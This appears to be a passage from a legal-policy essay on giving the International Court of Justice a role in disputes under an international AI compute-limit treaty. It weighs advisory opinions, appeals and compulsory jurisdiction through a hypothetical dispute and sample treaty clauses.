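Acheson, Posner and Yoo distrusted judges to decide matters of vital interest, while Lauterpacht, Helfer and Slaughter defended them. Guzman and Koremenos asked what each treaty needed. None of them was writing about AI, so applying their arguments to it is an inference from wars, arms control and trade. The arguments about AI itself come from the drafts and *Treaty-Following AI*, and mostly concern speed and secrecy.

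Acheson's reasoning favours leaving the Court out. A government that thinks a rival is about to build superintelligence will not wait for judges, and a clause it intends to ignore may discredit the rest of the treaty. Guzman and Koremenos offer another reason. If inspectors can detect an illegal training run quickly, and the other side can respond by resuming its own training, both states already have a reason to comply without a court. This argument is strongest for a treaty between two states of similar strength, such as the United States and China.

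Lauterpacht would have objected seriously to the If Anyone Builds It draft. It lets any party attack a data centre on "credible evidence" of a plan to build superintelligence, and only the council reviews the attack. He wanted a court to review such a decision afterwards. A council of governments is a poor substitute because the attacker and its allies may have seats on it.

Negotiators who want to exclude a court also have to say so in the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention a court, but the Marshall Islands still sued Britain. If an AI treaty left the subject out, Britain or Germany could face a similar suit under the optional clause, subject to their reservations, but the United States and China could not.

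A clause allowing referral by agreement commits a government to almost nothing, because it can refuse every time. Posner and Yoo would probably prefer this to any stronger role, since the parties keep control of what the judges decide. It may also help a government that wants to back down and, as Guzman noted, would like to blame the judges. But the Chemical Weapons Convention has such a clause and it has gone unused, which suggests that the clause adds little.

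Advisory opinions would suit disputes about what an AI treaty means, and there could be many such disputes. Under the draft, the director-general could immediately change the compute limit for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. A state that had just begun a lawful training run might argue that the director-general had exceeded this power. The Court could give an opinion on that question without seeing any secrets. Treaty-following agents would also need a single interpretation of the treaty, because agents from rival states might otherwise each comply with a different one.

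Governments would object, as Britain did over Chagos, that the accused state cannot stop the proceedings. The judges may also go beyond the question, as they did when asked about nuclear weapons. Defenders of courts would instead complain that a state can ignore the answer.

An AI agency would also need the UN General Assembly's permission to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, and the Assembly is divided on AI. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that in November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Western states opposed it even though it excluded military uses. An agency's founders would do well to obtain a standing authorization at the start, before states know which of them the first question will embarrass.

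### Appeals, and the airspace case of 2020

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, already has the kind of appeal process an AI agency might use. Its council of governments decides disputes about the 1944 aviation treaty without the votes of the states involved, and either side may appeal to the ICJ.

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft and accused Qatar of supporting terrorism. Qatar complained to the ICAO council. The four states objected that the closure was a lawful response to Qatar's own wrongs, which an aviation body had no power to judge. The council rejected the objection in June 2018, and they appealed the following month. On 14 July 2020 the Court dismissed their appeals. It held that a disagreement about the aviation treaty is still a disagreement about that treaty when it forms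 part of a wider dispute. It had rejected a similar argument from Iran in 1980. The governments reconciled in January 2021, before the council had ruled on whether the closure was lawful.

An appeal from the council to the Court fits what Helfer and Slaughter call constrained independence. Governments fill the council's seats, the council acts first, and the judges only review what it did. The Court would also start with a record compiled by specialists, which would help in disputes about chips and training code.

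An AI treaty should not copy the aviation treaty's rule that, with one exception for airlines, an appeal suspends the council's decision until the Court rules. A two-year delay let Qatar's opponents keep their airspace closed, but it might let a state finish training several AI systems. Acheson's followers could add that governments will not accept a verdict on anything vital from a council of their rivals. A current case is testing that claim. In May 2025 the ICAO council found Russia responsible for shooting down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, its first decision on the merits of a dispute between governments, and Russia appealed to the Court that September.

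### Compulsory jurisdiction, narrow and broad

The Court could have compulsory jurisdiction over the agency's operations, such as members' dues, inspectors' visas and inspectors' immunity from arrest. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft predict several treaties instead of one, as in the nuclear field, where states created the IAEA separately from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A court clause could then go in the agency's statute but not in the treaty that limits AI training. Abbott and Snidal's theory suggests that governments would tolerate this. This is consistent with the membership of the IAEA, whose statute has such a clause and which includes the United States, China and Russia.

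A court might also hear disputes over a duty to warn other states of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, said that Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. They could easily disagree about whether a particular incident qualified. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents already lets a party sue over a failure to warn, unless either side has opted out.

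A case about a narrow question can widen into a dispute over the larger issue behind it. In 1962 the Court advised that the cost of UN forces in the Congo and the Middle East was an expense that all members had to share. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay because they objected to the operations themselves. Under an AI treaty, Arland might arrest an inspector and accuse her of stealing a model. A suit about her immunity would soon turn into an argument about what she had seen in the laboratory. States have already used a treaty on racial discrimination to bring parts of wars before the Court, and applicants would surely see a similar opportunity in an AI treaty.

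The broadest role would let any member sue another for breaking the agreement's limits. Lauterpacht's followers have their strongest argument for this role when a treaty has many members, because the members need a way to act against one violator without abandoning the treaty. After The Gambia's case, a member would probably not have to show that the violation had injured it.

Governments would be alarmed for the same reason, since any other member could sue them over their most valuable technology. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that monitoring an AI agreement may already expose sensitive information, and a lawsuit would expose more because each side receives the other's documents. On Guzman's reasoning, the clause might deter enough cheating to be worth having among states that want a good reputation, but it probably would not deter a state that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive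 advantage. This is the role governments are least likely to accept, since no multilateral disarmament treaty has such a clause.

### A training run above the limit

Suppose a treaty limits every training run to 10²⁴ operations and lets a party refuse an inspection it considers harmful to its essential security. Arland reports a run of 6 × 10²³ operations. Bremia then intercepts a message saying that a military laboratory in Arland is training the same model further, with another 6 × 10²³ operations.

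Arland will not say whether the second run exists. It argues that two runs of this size would be lawful anyway, and it turns the inspectors away. The two states therefore disagree about both the law and the facts. The treaty does not specify whether further training counts as part of the first run, and nobody outside the laboratory has seen any second run. The If Anyone Builds It draft would avoid most of the legal problem by giving further training its own limit of 10²³.

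If the Court can hear a case only when both states agree, Arland can block one by refusing. It would not let judges ask about the laboratory, but it might submit only the legal question of whether the runs count as one, since it could then keep its secrets. The special agreement could also leave the security exception out of the case. The judgment would probably take two or more years, and it would bind both states. But even if the judges held that the runs counted as one, Arland could still deny that the second run happened, and Bremia would have nothing to take to the Security Council.

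The agency's council could put the same question to the Court without Arland's agreement, if a majority voted to do so and the General Assembly had authorized the agency to request opinions. The council could also ask whether the exception allows a state to refuse every inspection of a military site. Bremia would not have to reveal its intercept. The Court took seven months over its opinion on the West Bank barrier and nineteen over nuclear weapons, so the answer might arrive within a year or two. The opinion would not bind Arland, but the council could apply it from the next day to all members, including Bremia, whose own military laboratories may be doing the same thing.

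Arland's appeal would come later, after the council had looked at Bremia's evidence, found a violation and ordered Arland to hand over the laboratory's chips. Neither state could question the Court's jurisdiction, because both accepted the appeal clause when they joined. But the intercept would now be a serious problem. If the judges reviewed the facts, Arland would demand to see it. If they reviewed only the law, Arland might lose its chips on evidence it never had a chance to answer.

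Arland would have a fair chance of winning on the exception, because the word "considers" leaves the judges little to review. The ICAO appeals took two years. While Arland's appeal was pending, the council could use its own sanctions if the treaty kept its decision in force.

If the court had compulsory jurisdiction over breach, Bremia could sue on the day it read the message and ask for an interim order to stop the run and preserve the laboratory's records. Arland could not escape the case by withdrawing, because the draft requires twelve months' notice. But Arland's exception would most obviously cover a military laboratory, and it could limit the order, as a similar exception did in Iran's case over American sanctions.

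To win the final judgment, Bremia would have to give Arland the intercepted message, which would reveal how Bremia had obtained it. Bremia would more likely withhold the message and rely on Arland's refusal to admit inspectors, which is weak evidence. The judgment would take about four years, and Arland could veto its enforcement if it were a permanent member of the Security Council.

Any of these routes would let judges settle what counts as one run, but only inspectors are likely to find out whether the second run took place.

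### Court time and training time

The time a training run takes depends mainly on the number of chips. The If Anyone Builds It draft rates Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 990 trillion operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that rate, an assumed figure, reaching 10²⁴ operations takes:

| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days |
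| 100,000 | 7 hours |

The first row helps explain why the draft exempts groups of up to sixteen chips from monitoring. Readers can compare the other rows with the time the Court took in earlier proceedings.

| Proceeding | Time from request to ruling |
|---|---|
| Interim order, LaGrand (1999) | 1 day |
| Interim order, Ukraine v. Russia (2022) | 18 days |
| Interim order, South Africa v. Israel (2024) | 28 days |
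| Interim order, The Gambia v. Myanmar (2020) | 73 days |
| Appeals from the ICAO council (2020) | 2 years |
| Merits judgment, Nicaragua v. United States (1986) | 2 years 2 months |
| Merits judgment, The Gambia v. Myanmar (2026) | 7 years |

An order that took eighteen days could stop a training run on 1,000 chips if Bremia learned of the run in its first week. A run on 10,000 chips would be over before the hearing. Once the run was over, the order would have to forbid Arland to use or copy the model, and checking compliance with that is much harder than checking whether a data centre is running. The judges can act within a day, as they did in LaGrand, but they made that order without a hearing, and it concerned an execution whose date everyone knew.

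Final judgments face a different difficulty, because the limit in dispute may be out of date by the time the court rules. Miotti recognizes that better methods will let developers build dangerous systems with less computing, and proposes that states review the limits at least once a year. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 6 × 10²² after four years, about the average length of a case. After seven years, the length of the Myanmar case, it would take about 8 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the If Anyone Builds It draft requires a state to report a run. A ruling that Arland had exceeded the old limit would by then do little to contain the danger. A ruling on what "training run" means would still be useful, because the new limits would probably use the same term.

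### Sample clauses

A clause on advisory opinions might read:

> The Council may, by a majority of its members, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the interpretation of this Treaty. No member may vote on a request that concerns its own conduct. A request does not suspend any decision of the Council. The Council shall apply the opinion unless two-thirds of its members decide otherwise.

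The last sentence is the most likely to cause trouble, because it gives a non-binding opinion nearly the force of a judgment, and a government that wants no court will quickly notice. Without that sentence, the council could ignore any answer it disliked. The first sentence is less restrictive than it looks, because a question about interpretation can describe one state's conduct so exactly that the answer amounts to a verdict. Negotiators could require the council to ask only about rules that apply to every member, but the judges would still have to decide how to handle a general question that everyone knew was about Arland.

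A clause on appeals might read:

> A Party to a dispute may appeal against the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice within thirty days. The Court shall decide only whether the Council acted within its powers and interpreted this Treaty correctly. The decision remains in force during the appeal, but the Agency may not destroy equipment or data until the Court has ruled. Withdrawal from this Treaty does not end an appeal or prevent one against an earlier decision.

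Under this wording, a state cannot use an appeal to gain time for more training, and the agency cannot do anything that a successful appeal could not undo. But the wording assumes a clear line between law and fact, which may not exist. Whether Arland's second run was "part of" the first depends on both what the treaty means and what the engineers did. The clause also makes the council's findings of fact final, even though governments with a stake in the result will have voted on them.

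The clause does not forbid reservations, so the states with the most advanced AI could join the treaty and exempt themselves from appeals. If the clause did forbid reservations, those states might not join. Either version would be of little use if the treaty let each state decide for itself which inspections were compatible with its security.
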